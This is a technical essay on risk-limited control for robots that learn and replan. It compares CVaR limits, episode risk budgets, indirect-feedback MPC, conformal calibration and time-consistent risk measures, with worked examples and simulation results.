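The choice of later standard matters in practice when someone evaluates the agent partway through. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained neural networks to hedge an option on several shares, with daily trading over one year. One network minimised static CVaR and another minimised nested CVaR. The static network was better at reducing risk at the end of the year, which was its training objective. Over shorter horizons, the nested network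 had consistently lower risk. Its risk fell steadily as maturity approached, while the static network's risk rose.

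## What controllers that update a belief and replan can guarantee

A robot that learns during a task may replan many times a second, but the theorem behind its controller often covers one plan at a time. What the theorem implies for the whole task depends on how the controller treats its risk limit when it replans and on whether the posterior is right.

### A CVaR limit that starts afresh at every step

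The controller of Enwerem and colleagues, which pushes an object into an occupied slot, deals directly with a constraint that the robot is still learning. θ is the position and width of the slot. At each step, the controller looks for the sequence of movements that minimises

E(J) + λ CVaR(J), subject to CVaR_α(−M) ≤ 0

Here J is the cost of the next 12 steps, λ sets the weight on unusually high costs, and M is the smallest safety margin during those steps. The margin combines the clearance around the object with limits on contact force and grip load, and it is negative if the robot violates any of them. Because M depends only on the worst moment, a brief violation counts the same as a long one of equal depth. The robot makes the first movement, updates its posterior and solves the problem again with the same limit.

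For a single solve, the limit guarantees that the robot stays safe over those 12 steps with probability at least α. CVaR averages the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so the mildest outcome in that share can't be worse than the average. If that average is at most zero, the mildest outcome is safe, and so is every outcome outside that share.

Theorem 3 of the paper covers repeated solves. If the controller solves its problem at T successive steps and meets the CVaR limit every time, then

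Pr(M_1 ≥ 0, M_2 ≥ 0, …, M_T ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − T(1 − α)

where M_j is the margin over the steps predicted at the j-th solve. This is a union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. At level 0.95, the right-hand side is 5% after 19 solves and zero after 20. The controller acts every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so the guarantee runs out after one second.

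The bound is also loose. Each prediction covers 0.6 seconds, but the robot carries out only the first 0.05, so much of the risk in the sum may come from movements it never makes. If the posterior takes into account that no violation has occurred so far, multiplying the chances of survival gives a better figure of 0.95^20, or about 36%, which is still far below 95%.

The example of the agent with the unknown level shows how much risk such a controller can accumulate. Its θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its loss is now its level minus θ. A limit of zero on the 95% CVaR allows a first level of 0.025, the average of the lowest 5% of θ values. If the agent resets this limit after each safe step, it reaches a level of 1 − 0.975^n after n steps. Its total risk of exceeding θ is 22.4% after 10 steps and 39.7% after 20.

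### The stowing trials

Enwerem and colleagues tested the controller in a physics simulator. The slot left 8.75 mm of clearance on each side of the object, and the initial uncertainty about its position had a standard deviation of 12 mm in each direction. They ran 11 trials per setting.

| | CVaR level 0.5 | CVaR level 0.90 | CVaR level 0.95 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful placements | 55% | 73% | 82% | 50% |
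| Trials with exterior contact | 27% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest exterior force | 1,118 N | 0 | 0 | 1 N |
| Smallest margin | −28.4 mm | −23.4 mm | −23.4 mm | −28.2 mm |

The baseline plans for the posterior mean of θ and leaves CVaR out of both the objective and the limit. As Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge, its result therefore can't isolate the effect of the CVaR limit.

The trials are too few to establish much. Success rates of 82% and 55% correspond to nine and six trials out of 11, a gap that chance could easily produce. The baseline's 50% is impossible with 11 trials, and the paper doesn't explain it. At 95% confidence, 11 trials without contact are compatible with a true contact rate of up to 24%. The smallest margin was negative in every setting, which is a violation by the controller's own definition, and the paper doesn't explain why this was so even where the table lists no contact.

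Enwerem and colleagues also caution that the controller they ran does not enforce the exact constraint. It samples 64 movement sequences, simulates each under 16 values of θ, and adds a penalty to the score of any sequence whose estimated CVaR is above zero. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with better scores. A sequence that breaks the limit can still contribute to the average. Even an average of safe sequences may be unsafe, for example if half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The theorems apply to the exact problem, which this procedure only approximates. The controller also needs about 1.2 seconds of computing for each 50-millisecond step.

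### A budget that lasts the whole episode

A planner that scales each plan's limit to its length of N steps can still exceed the episode's allowance by a factor of N, because it may take each plan's whole share of risk in the first step. Huang and colleagues avoid this by keeping one budget for the whole episode. They aim for a bound of the form

Pr(violation within T steps) ≤ B + εT

where B is the initial budget and ε is a top-up that the designer may allow at each step. With ε = 0, B is the violation allowance δ.

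Before each action, the controller looks for a plan whose predicted risk fits within the remaining budget. For every step, it counts the chance of a collision at that step and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop that begins there. After each action, it deducts both amounts for that step from the budget. If no plan fits at the next step, the vehicle stops, and the risk of that stop has already been deducted. The proof is by induction. After every action, either a new plan fits within the remaining budget or the vehicle stops, and the deductions cover both cases.

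This arrangement lets the controller be optimistic about later steps. It calculates the risk of its next action, and of stopping straight afterwards, without assuming that any new observation will arrive. For later steps, it may assume that it will observe whatever is most likely, which allows less cautious plans. If that assumption is wrong, the plan can be poor, but the controller can't exceed its risk budget, because every deduction from the budget uses the stricter calculation.

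At the simulated T-junction, where the collision limit was 1%, the budget controller collided in 1.0% of trials, and a controller with the same optimistic predictions but no budget collided in 1.5%. The 1.5% rate is weak evidence of a violation, because in 1,000 trials a controller with a true rate of 1% would have at least 15 collisions about one time in 12.

In a second simulation, a truck has to turn left while an oncoming truck either turns right, with probability 0.7, or goes straight. This is closer to the case of an unknown constraint, because the other driver's intention is hidden and stays the same throughout the encounter. With a risk limit of one in a million, the budget controller's average cost was 9.6% lower than that of the controller that reset its limit. None of the controllers collided in 1,000 trials, but that is far too few trials to test such a small limit.

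Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real truck among virtual obstacles, with a risk budget of 10⁻⁵ and a top-up of 10⁻⁶ per step. The planner stayed within the budget. The truck replanned 20 times a second, so if the top-up is added at every replan, the permitted risk grows by 7.2 percentage points per hour. A designer who wants a fixed budget for a long task has to set the top-up to zero.

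### Constraints that ignore new measurements

Another family of controllers protects the original guarantee by keeping new measurements out of the constraints. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, developed this method for linear systems with random disturbances. They split the state x into a nominal part z, which follows the plan as if nothing disturbed it, and an error e:

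x = z + e, where each step changes the error to (A + BK) × (previous error) + w

The matrices A and B describe how the system moves and responds to commands, K is a fixed rule for correcting deviations, and w is the latest disturbance. The equation for e does not depend on the plan, so the designer can work out the distribution of the error at every future step before the episode begins.

The controller shrinks the safe region by a margin that contains the error with the required probability p, and keeps z inside the smaller region. When it replans, it starts z from the value that the previous plan predicted, regardless of the measured state, so the rest of the old plan is always available. The measured state affects only the cost that the controller uses to choose a plan.

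The resulting guarantee is that the system is safe at each step k with probability at least p, as judged at the start. The guarantee applies to each step separately, so a designer with a risk limit for the whole episode has to add up the risks of the steps. It also doesn't limit the risk given the latest measurement. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene had this kind of controller in mind when they objected to planning from a fictitious state.

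Hewing and colleagues tested the method on a system with a position and a speed, and required the speed to stay within bounds with 80% probability at every step. In 1,000 simulations, at most 8.0% of runs broke the speed bounds at any one step. When the actuator had only a fifth of the strength that the controller assumed, this figure rose to 19.8%, just under the permitted 20%. The proof doesn't cover that case, and the rate probably stayed under 20% only because it was so far below that to begin with. A version that planned from the measured state whenever it could had a rate of 11.0%, but its cost was 60% higher.

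Schießl, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints*, extend indirect feedback to CVaR and other risk measures. Suppose the limit is ρ(x) ≤ d for a single coordinate of the state. The controller keeps z at or below d − ρ(e) in every run, so

ρ(z + e) ≤ d − ρ(e) + ρ(e) = d

The argument requires only that a higher loss is never less risky and that adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to the risk. CVaR does not obey the tower rule, but this does not matter here because the controller never recomputes the CVaR after an observation. If the error is normal with standard deviation σ, CVaR at level 0.95 requires a margin of 2.06σ, compared with 1.64σ for a 5% chance constraint. In 15,000 simulated runs of a voltage converter with CVaR at level 0.6, the limit held at every step.

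### Why optimised feedback breaks the argument

Both proofs need K to stay fixed. A controller can often do better if it also re-optimises how it will respond to disturbances, but its choice then depends on the disturbances it has already seen. The error is no longer independent of the optimisation, and its distribution is no longer the one the designer calculated.

For example, suppose the agent with the unknown level has a risk allowance of 5%, and a sensor is about to reveal whether θ is above or below 0.5. The first rule sets the level at 0.05 if θ is below 0.5, which has a risk of 10%, and at 0.5 otherwise, which has no risk. The second sets it at zero if θ is below 0.5, which has no risk, and at 0.55 otherwise, which has a risk of 10%. Before the reading, each rule has a total risk of 5%, so both meet the allowance. But an agent that waits for the reading and then picks whichever rule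 allows the higher level always ends up with a 10% risk.

Bartos and colleagues simulated a heated building in which the room had to stay above 21°C with a probability of 70% at each step. When they combined indirect feedback with optimised responses, the room stayed above 21°C at the worst step in 0.0% of 5,000 runs.

The proposed controller, which constrains each new plan to be at least as safe as the old one, does use the new measurements. At its worst step, it met the requirement in 69.4% of runs, or 69.7% with a looser condition on the end of the plan. Both figures are within sampling error of 70%.

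Under the stricter version, replanning had almost the same average cost as a policy computed once at the start. The less restrictive version lowered the cost by about 4%. In both versions, the required probability can fall after bad news. If the old plan has become certain to break a constraint at some step, the required probability is zero, and the constraint no longer restricts the new plan at that step.

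### Whether the proofs survive a learned constraint

Enwerem and colleagues' theorems already include an unknown θ in the safety margin. The other proofs are about random disturbances or moving obstacles, and they apply to an unknown θ to different degrees.

Huang and colleagues' proof uses the agent's belief about the state, so one can add θ to the state as a constant coordinate. The agent still needs a fallback that is safe under every candidate θ. For a gripper squeezing a part of unknown strength, the fallback might be to let go, if dropping the part is acceptable.

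The planner adds up the risk of each step, so it could also count the same risk repeatedly, as in the earlier sum that gave 50% for staying at 0.05. The optimistic predictions avoid this because the agent expects to find the first step safe, after which the other nine carry no risk.

Indirect feedback still works if θ only determines where the boundary lies. No command affects the boundary's position, so the controller can treat it as part of the error and calculate the margin from b_0. The agent with the unknown level must then stay at or below 0.05 for the whole episode, or 0.025 with a CVaR limit at level 0.95. Even if a sensor later reveals that θ is above 0.5, the agent can't go higher, because the margin is still based on b_0.

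The proof fails if θ affects how the system moves, as an unknown payload does. The error then depends on the commands, so the designer can't calculate its distribution in advance. Hewing and colleagues' weak actuator caused an error of this type.

The general argument of Bartos and colleagues does not require a linear system. It should also cover an unknown θ, by the same reasoning as for Wang and Gros's rule, if the agent evaluates both the old and the new plan using its posterior. But their algorithm relies on formulas for normal distributions, and they leave uncertain systems to future work.

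### One boundary, and an average over many

Suppose the true limit in the example is 0.3. The agent that resets a 5% chance constraint reaches a level of 0.265 at its sixth step and 0.302 at its seventh, so for this part the first six steps have no risk and the seventh is certain to break the constraint. Just before the seventh step, the agent calculates a risk of 5%. This is correct given its belief at that point, which assigns a 5% probability to θ lying between 0.265 and 0.302.

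The stated risk is thus an average over the prior. The table shows the total risk over ten steps under the original prior, under a different distribution of θ that the agent doesn't know about, and for θ = 0.3.

| Rule | Level at step 10 | θ uniform on 0–1 | θ uniform on 0–0.5 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a 5% chance constraint | 0.401 | 40.1% | 80.3% | 100% |
| Reset a CVaR limit at level 0.95 | 0.224 | 22.4% | 44.7% | 0 |
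| 5% budget, or indirect feedback at 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Indirect feedback with CVaR at level 0.95 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 5% | 0 |

### Wrong priors and wrong sensor models

The fourth column is exactly double the third because a uniform distribution on 0–0.5 makes each of the lower values of θ twice as likely as the agent's prior does. There is a general bound of this kind. Let A be the event of a violation, and suppose that the true distribution p makes no value of θ more than c times as likely as b_0 does. Then for any policy,

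true risk = Σ p(θ) Pr(A | θ) ≤ c Σ b_0(θ) Pr(A | θ) = c × stated risk

A designer who believes the prior's probabilities are off by at most a factor of c can account for that error by dividing the risk allowance by c. CVaR at level α covers the same type of error, since it allows for any outcome being up to 1/(1 − α) times as likely as it is under the prior.

The bound applies to the whole episode as judged from the start, but the error in a later conditional risk can be much larger. By the tenth step, the resetting agent still calculates a risk of 5%, but if θ is uniform on 0–0.5, the true risk for an agent that has survived so far is 24%. The agent can learn little about this error from surviving, because survival shows only that θ is above its current level. Each reset therefore relies on the part of the prior above that level, which the agent has not yet tested.

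No finite c exists if the prior gives the true θ zero probability. The arm that hit an unmodelled box next to the shelf had such a prior.

The posterior also depends on p(z | θ), the model of the evidence. Enwerem and colleagues assume that the errors in successive observations are independent. Suppose that each camera image misplaces the slot by about 12 mm. After 16 images, an agent assuming independence will believe that its average is accurate to 3 mm, since 12/√16 = 3. If the camera is out of alignment and every image has the same error, the average is still wrong by 12 mm, which is more than the 8.75 mm of clearance. Taking more images would not reduce this error, but it would make the agent more confident in the average.

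### Sampled beliefs and the choice of plan

Even with the right prior and sensor model, a controller usually has to approximate the posterior. Enwerem and colleagues' controller estimates CVaR at level 0.95 as the loss under the worst of 16 sampled values of θ. If the samples are independent, there is a 44% chance (0.95^16) that none comes from the worst 5% of the posterior.

Updating the weights can make the sample even less informative. After several updates, a few candidates often carry almost all of the weight, as Vahs, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*. Their controller moves the candidates towards likely values of θ while pushing them away from each other. It then smooths the result into a continuous distribution, so the estimated risk depends partly on the amount of smoothing.

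Optimisation makes sampling errors more harmful because it favours plans whose risk the sample underestimates. In the example, an agent that draws 16 values of θ from its prior and uses the highest level that is safe for all of them chooses the lowest of the 16. The true risk of this level is 1/17 on average, or 5.9%, whereas the exact CVaR limit at level 0.95 would have allowed 2.5%.

### What conformal calibration repairs

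Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction to correct for sample size. To test a plan, the controller draws k values of θ from its posterior, simulates the plan under each, and ranks the results from safest to least safe. The plan passes if the result in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, is safe. The method works because the result for a new value from the same distribution is equally likely to fall into any of the k + 1 places in the ranking.

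To certify a plan at 95% (δ = 5%), the test needs at least 19 samples. With exactly 19, all must be safe, and with 100, up to four may be unsafe.

For the agent with the unknown level, the correction is exact on average. The highest level that passes with 19 samples is the lowest of the 19 values, and its true risk averages 1/20, or 5%. The risk is above 10% in 13.5% of sets of 19 samples.

The underlying lemma supports only this average. It limits the probability that a given plan passes and then fails. Vahs and colleagues present the guarantee as a property of every plan that passes, but a plan with a true risk of 20% will pass 19 samples about 1.4% of the time, and its risk is still 20% afterwards.

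The difference matters when a planner tests many plans. In the example, any θ that makes one level unsafe also makes every higher level unsafe. But if the plans fail for unrelated reasons, the planner has many chances to find one that passes by luck. If it tests 64 plans, each with a true risk of 20% and each against its own 19 samples, the probability that at least one passes is about 60%. The planner can reduce this danger by choosing a plan first and then testing it against new samples, provided that it doesn't repeat this until a plan passes.

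Conformal calibration doesn't stop risk from accumulating when the limit is reset at each step either. If the agent draws 19 new samples from its posterior after each safe step and moves up to the lowest one, each step has an average conditional risk of 5%. The total risk after ten steps is 40.1%, the same as with exact calculations.

The test also does not correct a wrong posterior, since the samples come from that posterior. Vahs and colleagues state that their guarantee requires samples from the true distribution of θ, and that a poor approximation may occasionally violate the guarantee. They find the approximation accurate enough in practice, but in their experiments the unknowns are properties of the robot, such as the length of a cable below a small drone, and the region to avoid is known.

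Real data, unlike samples from the posterior, can guarantee an average risk whatever the prior was. If a designer measures the strength of 19 parts from the same batch as the one in the gripper and sets the level at the strength of the weakest, the average risk is 5%. The arm at the shelf has no such data, because there is only one shelf and its edge is in one place, so its 5% is only as reliable as b_0 and the sensor model.

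## Whether the first limit or the latest posterior should bind the agent

Even a robot with an accurate posterior and unlimited computing time needs a rule for what to do when its estimated risk rises above the limit. In the earlier sensor example, the plan's risk of a violation is 5% at the start and rises to 20% after a bad reading. A designer who set a 5% limit could want the robot to continue, because the plan met the limit when the robot adopted it, or to stop, because the risk is now four times the limit.

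### For the limit set at the start

A designer who accepts a 5% violation rate usually means the rate across many episodes. In 1,000 runs of the sensor example, about 250 produce a bad reading and 50 end in a violation, which matches the accepted rate. A robot that stops after every bad reading abandons about 250 tasks to prevent those 50 violations. A designer who preferred that result could have set a lower allowance.

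Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, illustrate this view with an imagined Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot is deployed, the agency makes its owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They propose six axioms for setting it, and the first four amount to the conditions for a coherent risk measure. The fifth requires that when two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both equals the sum of the separate deposits, because neither cost can offset the other. The sixth, law invariance, requires the same deposit for any two tasks with the same distribution of costs. The measures that satisfy all six are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

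The agency sets the deposit once, and for a given plan the eventual bills don't depend on when the robot learned each fact. This fits a limit judged from the start, although Majumdar and Pavone recommend a different approach for sequences of decisions.

The economist Mark Machina made a related argument in 1989 in defence of people who don't maximise expected utility. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The child who loses asks for another toss, pointing out that the mother still prefers a toss to a certain outcome. Machina answers that she should refuse, because the child has already had a fair chance and that chance still counts. By the same reasoning, a robot with a bad reading has already had its chance of a good one, and an assessment that leaves this out is incomplete.

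The argument from long-run rates is weaker for a single robot at a single shelf, because there may be no other episodes with more favorable evidence to lower the average. The initial 5% then reflects the designer's uncertainty at the start, and the later 20% reflects more evidence about the same shelf.

### For the latest posterior

A robot that continues after the bad reading knows that it has a 20% chance of causing damage and that it could stop. Good readings in other episodes don't reduce that chance. The general principle, which Majumdar and Pavone call the local property, is that a robot's best decision should not depend on scenarios it knows can no longer occur.

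Ho and colleagues appeal to the same intuition when they criticise the rover's behaviour as "stochastic self-destruction". Shapiro and Pichler point out that an agent that minimises CVaR with a fixed threshold η also violates the principle, because it chose η by considering outcomes that may since have become impossible.

It also matters who bears the risk. Suppose each episode involves a different patient whom the robot lifts out of bed. A patient whose episode produces a bad reading faces a 20% risk of injury, and the other patients' safety does not compensate them for it. Every patient faced the same 5% risk before the reading and might have agreed to it, but that is hard to use as a justification if nobody asked them, or if the robot could still stop and call a nurse.

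Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, go further and argue that time consistency is incompatible with continual learning. They say an agent is not time-consistent if new information can change its mind about which of two things is riskier.

This is too strong. Expected cost is time-consistent, yet an agent that minimizes it will prefer tunnel A to a certain damage of 5 after a good reading, when the tunnel's expected damage is 2, and prefer the certain damage after a bad reading, when the tunnel's expected damage is 8. Time consistency only rules out ranking two options one way after every possible observation and the opposite way beforehand.

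Their objection to static measures is more convincing. A static measure for an episode of fixed length ignores what happens afterwards, and one for an infinite sequence of costs would require unlimited memory. A robot that works for years has no obvious point from which to start measuring its risk. If the designer treats each day as a new episode, the robot's 5% allowance in effect resets every morning.

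### For agreement between present and future choices

An agent that abandons its own plans can end up worse off, as the rover did when it approached tunnel A and then turned away. In his study of consumption, Strotz described two remedies for someone who foresees abandoning a plan. The person can bind themselves in advance (precommitment) or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. The rover would apply the second remedy by taking tunnel B immediately.

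An agent that minimises a nested measure by working backwards applies the second remedy automatically, because it fixes its later choices before its present one. Chow and Pavone call time consistency "an essential requirement" for rational decisions in risk-sensitive control. Majumdar and Pavone warn that an agent without time consistency may deliberately incur losses, or may declare a limit feasible when it could not meet that limit under any outcome. They recommend using a measure at each step that satisfies their axioms, and nesting the results.

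They concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret than a single measure of total cost, and leave open whether one can avoid this. The recommendation also conflicts with their sixth axiom, because nested measures are generally not law-invariant. In the sensor example, the agency would demand twice the deposit if the robot took a reading and ignored it, even though the distribution of bills would be the same.

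This is one of the conflicts behind Shapiro and Pichler's conclusion that time consistency is at odds with several desirable properties of risk measures. They suggest interpreting the nested value as the total of a series of insurance premiums, where the owner buys cover at each step for the period up to the next one. On this interpretation, the nested value of 1 in the sensor example makes sense, because after a bad reading the next premium will be 1, and the owner has to insure against that too. But a designer who cares only about damaged shelves never pays these premiums.

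Nesting doesn't guarantee that every optimal plan is time-consistent. Shapiro and Pichler note that nested CVaR allows the same kind of ties as the worst case, because improvements outside the tail don't affect CVaR. The designer can select a consistent plan by solving the problem backwards, or can mix a small share of expected loss into the CVaR at each step. With the mixture, every improvement counts, so all optimal plans are time-consistent.

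They also make a more basic objection to consistency as a goal: in any problem, a designer can achieve it by choosing a suitable standard for the agent to judge its plan by later. Showing that an agent never departs from its plan therefore means little until the designer has justified that standard.

### Three kinds of CVaR on the same task

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three ways for an agent to use CVaR. Precommitted CVaR is the static measure combined with precommitment, fixed CVaR reapplies the original level at every step to all outcomes still possible, and nested CVaR is the measure described earlier.

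Precommitted and fixed CVaR can lead to different choices. In a small example, an agent has a 90% chance of receiving 2. Otherwise it must choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At level 0.9, CVaR averages the worst 10% of outcomes, which at the start are exactly the cases where the agent has to choose. The gamble is therefore valued at its mean of 0.7, and the precommitted agent plans to take it. An agent with fixed CVaR makes the same plan, but when it has to choose, it recalculates the gamble's CVaR as −2 and takes the certain 0.

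Gagne and Dayan then simulated all three on a grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move left or right. It receives 3 for leaving on the right, which is the goal, and loses 2 for leaving on the left, which amounts to quitting. Any move may also push it down a row, and this is twice as likely when it heads right. If it falls off the bottom, into a lava pit, it loses 15. They calculated a policy for each kind of CVaR at level 0.82:

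- With precommitted CVaR, the agent heads for the goal from every square, including those directly above the lava. Had it started in the bottom row at the same level, it would have quit.
- With fixed CVaR, it sets out for the goal, then turns back and tries to quit if it gets pushed down to the second or third row.
- With nested CVaR, it quits at once.

At much higher or lower levels, the three policies are more alike, and the agent either quits from the start or heads for the goal from every square.

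The bottom row shows the conflict between the first limit and the latest posterior. When outcomes are evaluated from the start, an agent near the lava is already in one of its worst outcomes, and continuing raises the average of those worst outcomes.

In a second grid, from *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), the agent has to pass a lava pit to reach a goal. With nested CVaR it goes straight up to the top row, crosses, and comes down at the end. With precommitted CVaR it takes a riskier route at first, then keeps further from the pit if nothing goes wrong. The precommitted agent's level rises after good luck, just as it falls after bad luck in the first grid.

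The same paper shows why nested CVaR values are hard to compare between tasks. In one example, each stage of a task pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At level 0.9, nested CVaR values four such stages at −4, as though the agent were certain to lose every time, and each further stage subtracts another 1. The static CVaR of the four-stage total is about +0.88. Dividing the same work into more steps can therefore greatly change its nested risk.

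The simulations are limited because the agent knows all the probabilities and learns nothing about the constraint. In the first grid, the precommitted policy also may not be optimal, because it comes from Chow, Tamar and colleagues' changing-level method, which Hau and colleagues later showed can select the wrong plan. The policy's boldness after bad luck is still to be expected, since the robot on the slippery floor behaved the same way under an exact calculation.

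Gagne and Dayan make modest claims about people. They reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a well-known experiment in which each of 200 trials involves two successive decisions. A CVaR model fitted the choices slightly better on average than an expected-value model, but it fitted better for only 40% of participants. Many of these people appeared strongly risk-averse, and Gagne and Dayan argue that this risk aversion was mistaken in earlier analyses for slow learning or a habit of repeating choices.

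The three kinds of CVaR gave equivalent results on these data because the task is too simple to separate them, so the study gives no evidence about which kind people use. Gagne and Dayan propose basing future experiments on the grids, for instance by letting people buy insurance at the start against being pushed down. They expect people to abandon an earlier commitment when past losses seem irreversible. Even a clear result would describe how people handle risk, and a designer could still want a robot to behave differently.

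### When the agent would rather not look

Applying the limit at every posterior can give an agent a reason to avoid information. In the cave as Ho and colleagues first describe it, tunnel B has no rocks, so going through it does no damage. Suppose the rover can switch off its sensor, and the rewards are 12 for A and 10 for B. If it enters A without looking, its expected damage is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which equals the limit. If it looks, it may enter A only after a good reading, which occurs half the time.

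| Plan | Reward | Expected damage | Allowed by a limit of 5 at every posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A without looking | 12 | 5 | Yes |
| Look, then enter A after either reading | 12 | 5 | No |
| Look, then enter A only after a good reading | 11 | 1 | Yes |
| Take B | 10 | 0 | Yes |

Looking would cut the rover's expected damage from 5 to 1 and reduce its reward by only 1. But the rover gets no credit for reducing damage further below the limit, so it earns more by not looking. The rule is meant to stop the rover from knowingly doing something dangerous, and the rover can comply by not finding out whether its action is dangerous.

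Ho and colleagues' simulations show a similar tradeoff when tunnel B is also risky. The agent that committed to B without taking the reading did more damage on average than the one that took it and replanned, but it earned much more.

Information can sometimes help an agent under such a limit. The agent with the unknown level gained from its sensor because a favorable reading permitted levels that had been forbidden. The rover in the cave, however, is already allowed to enter A, so a reading can only take that option away.

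The same incentive arises under any rule that checks the next action against the current posterior. This includes the running budget of Huang and colleagues, since a bad reading can raise an action's risk above the remaining budget. An agent that resets its limit also has this incentive, provided it foresees how it will respond to the reading.

With nested CVaR, an observation can raise or lower the risk even if the agent ignores it, so the agent can have an incentive either to add observations or to avoid them. It could therefore get a forbidden plan accepted by adding an observation that it intends to ignore.

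Under a limit that applies only at the start, a free reading can't reduce the reward, because the agent can always ignore it. The same is true under Wang and Gros's rule, since the old plan stays available after any reading. But neither rule requires the rover to act on a reading, so it may still enter A after a bad one.

One remedy is to require the observation. If the rover must take a reading before it enters A, its best permitted plan is to enter only after a good reading, which brings a reward of 11 and an expected damage of 1. However, the designer must know in advance which readings matter and specify their quality. Otherwise the rover could comply by pointing its sensor at the tunnel from too far away to detect anything.

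Another remedy is to penalize expected damage. If each unit of damage subtracts λ from the rover's reward, entering A without looking is worth 12 − 5λ, looking first is worth 11 − λ, and taking B is worth 10. The rover looks first when λ is between 0.25 and 1. When λ is higher, it takes B immediately, and when λ is lower, it still prefers to enter A without looking.

The penalty works when it is above 0.25 per unit of damage, because the rover would then turn away from A after a bad reading even without a limit, so it loses nothing by obeying one. A penalty alone doesn't cap the damage, so the designer may want to keep the limit as well. Choosing the penalty also means deciding how much task value a unit of damage is worth.
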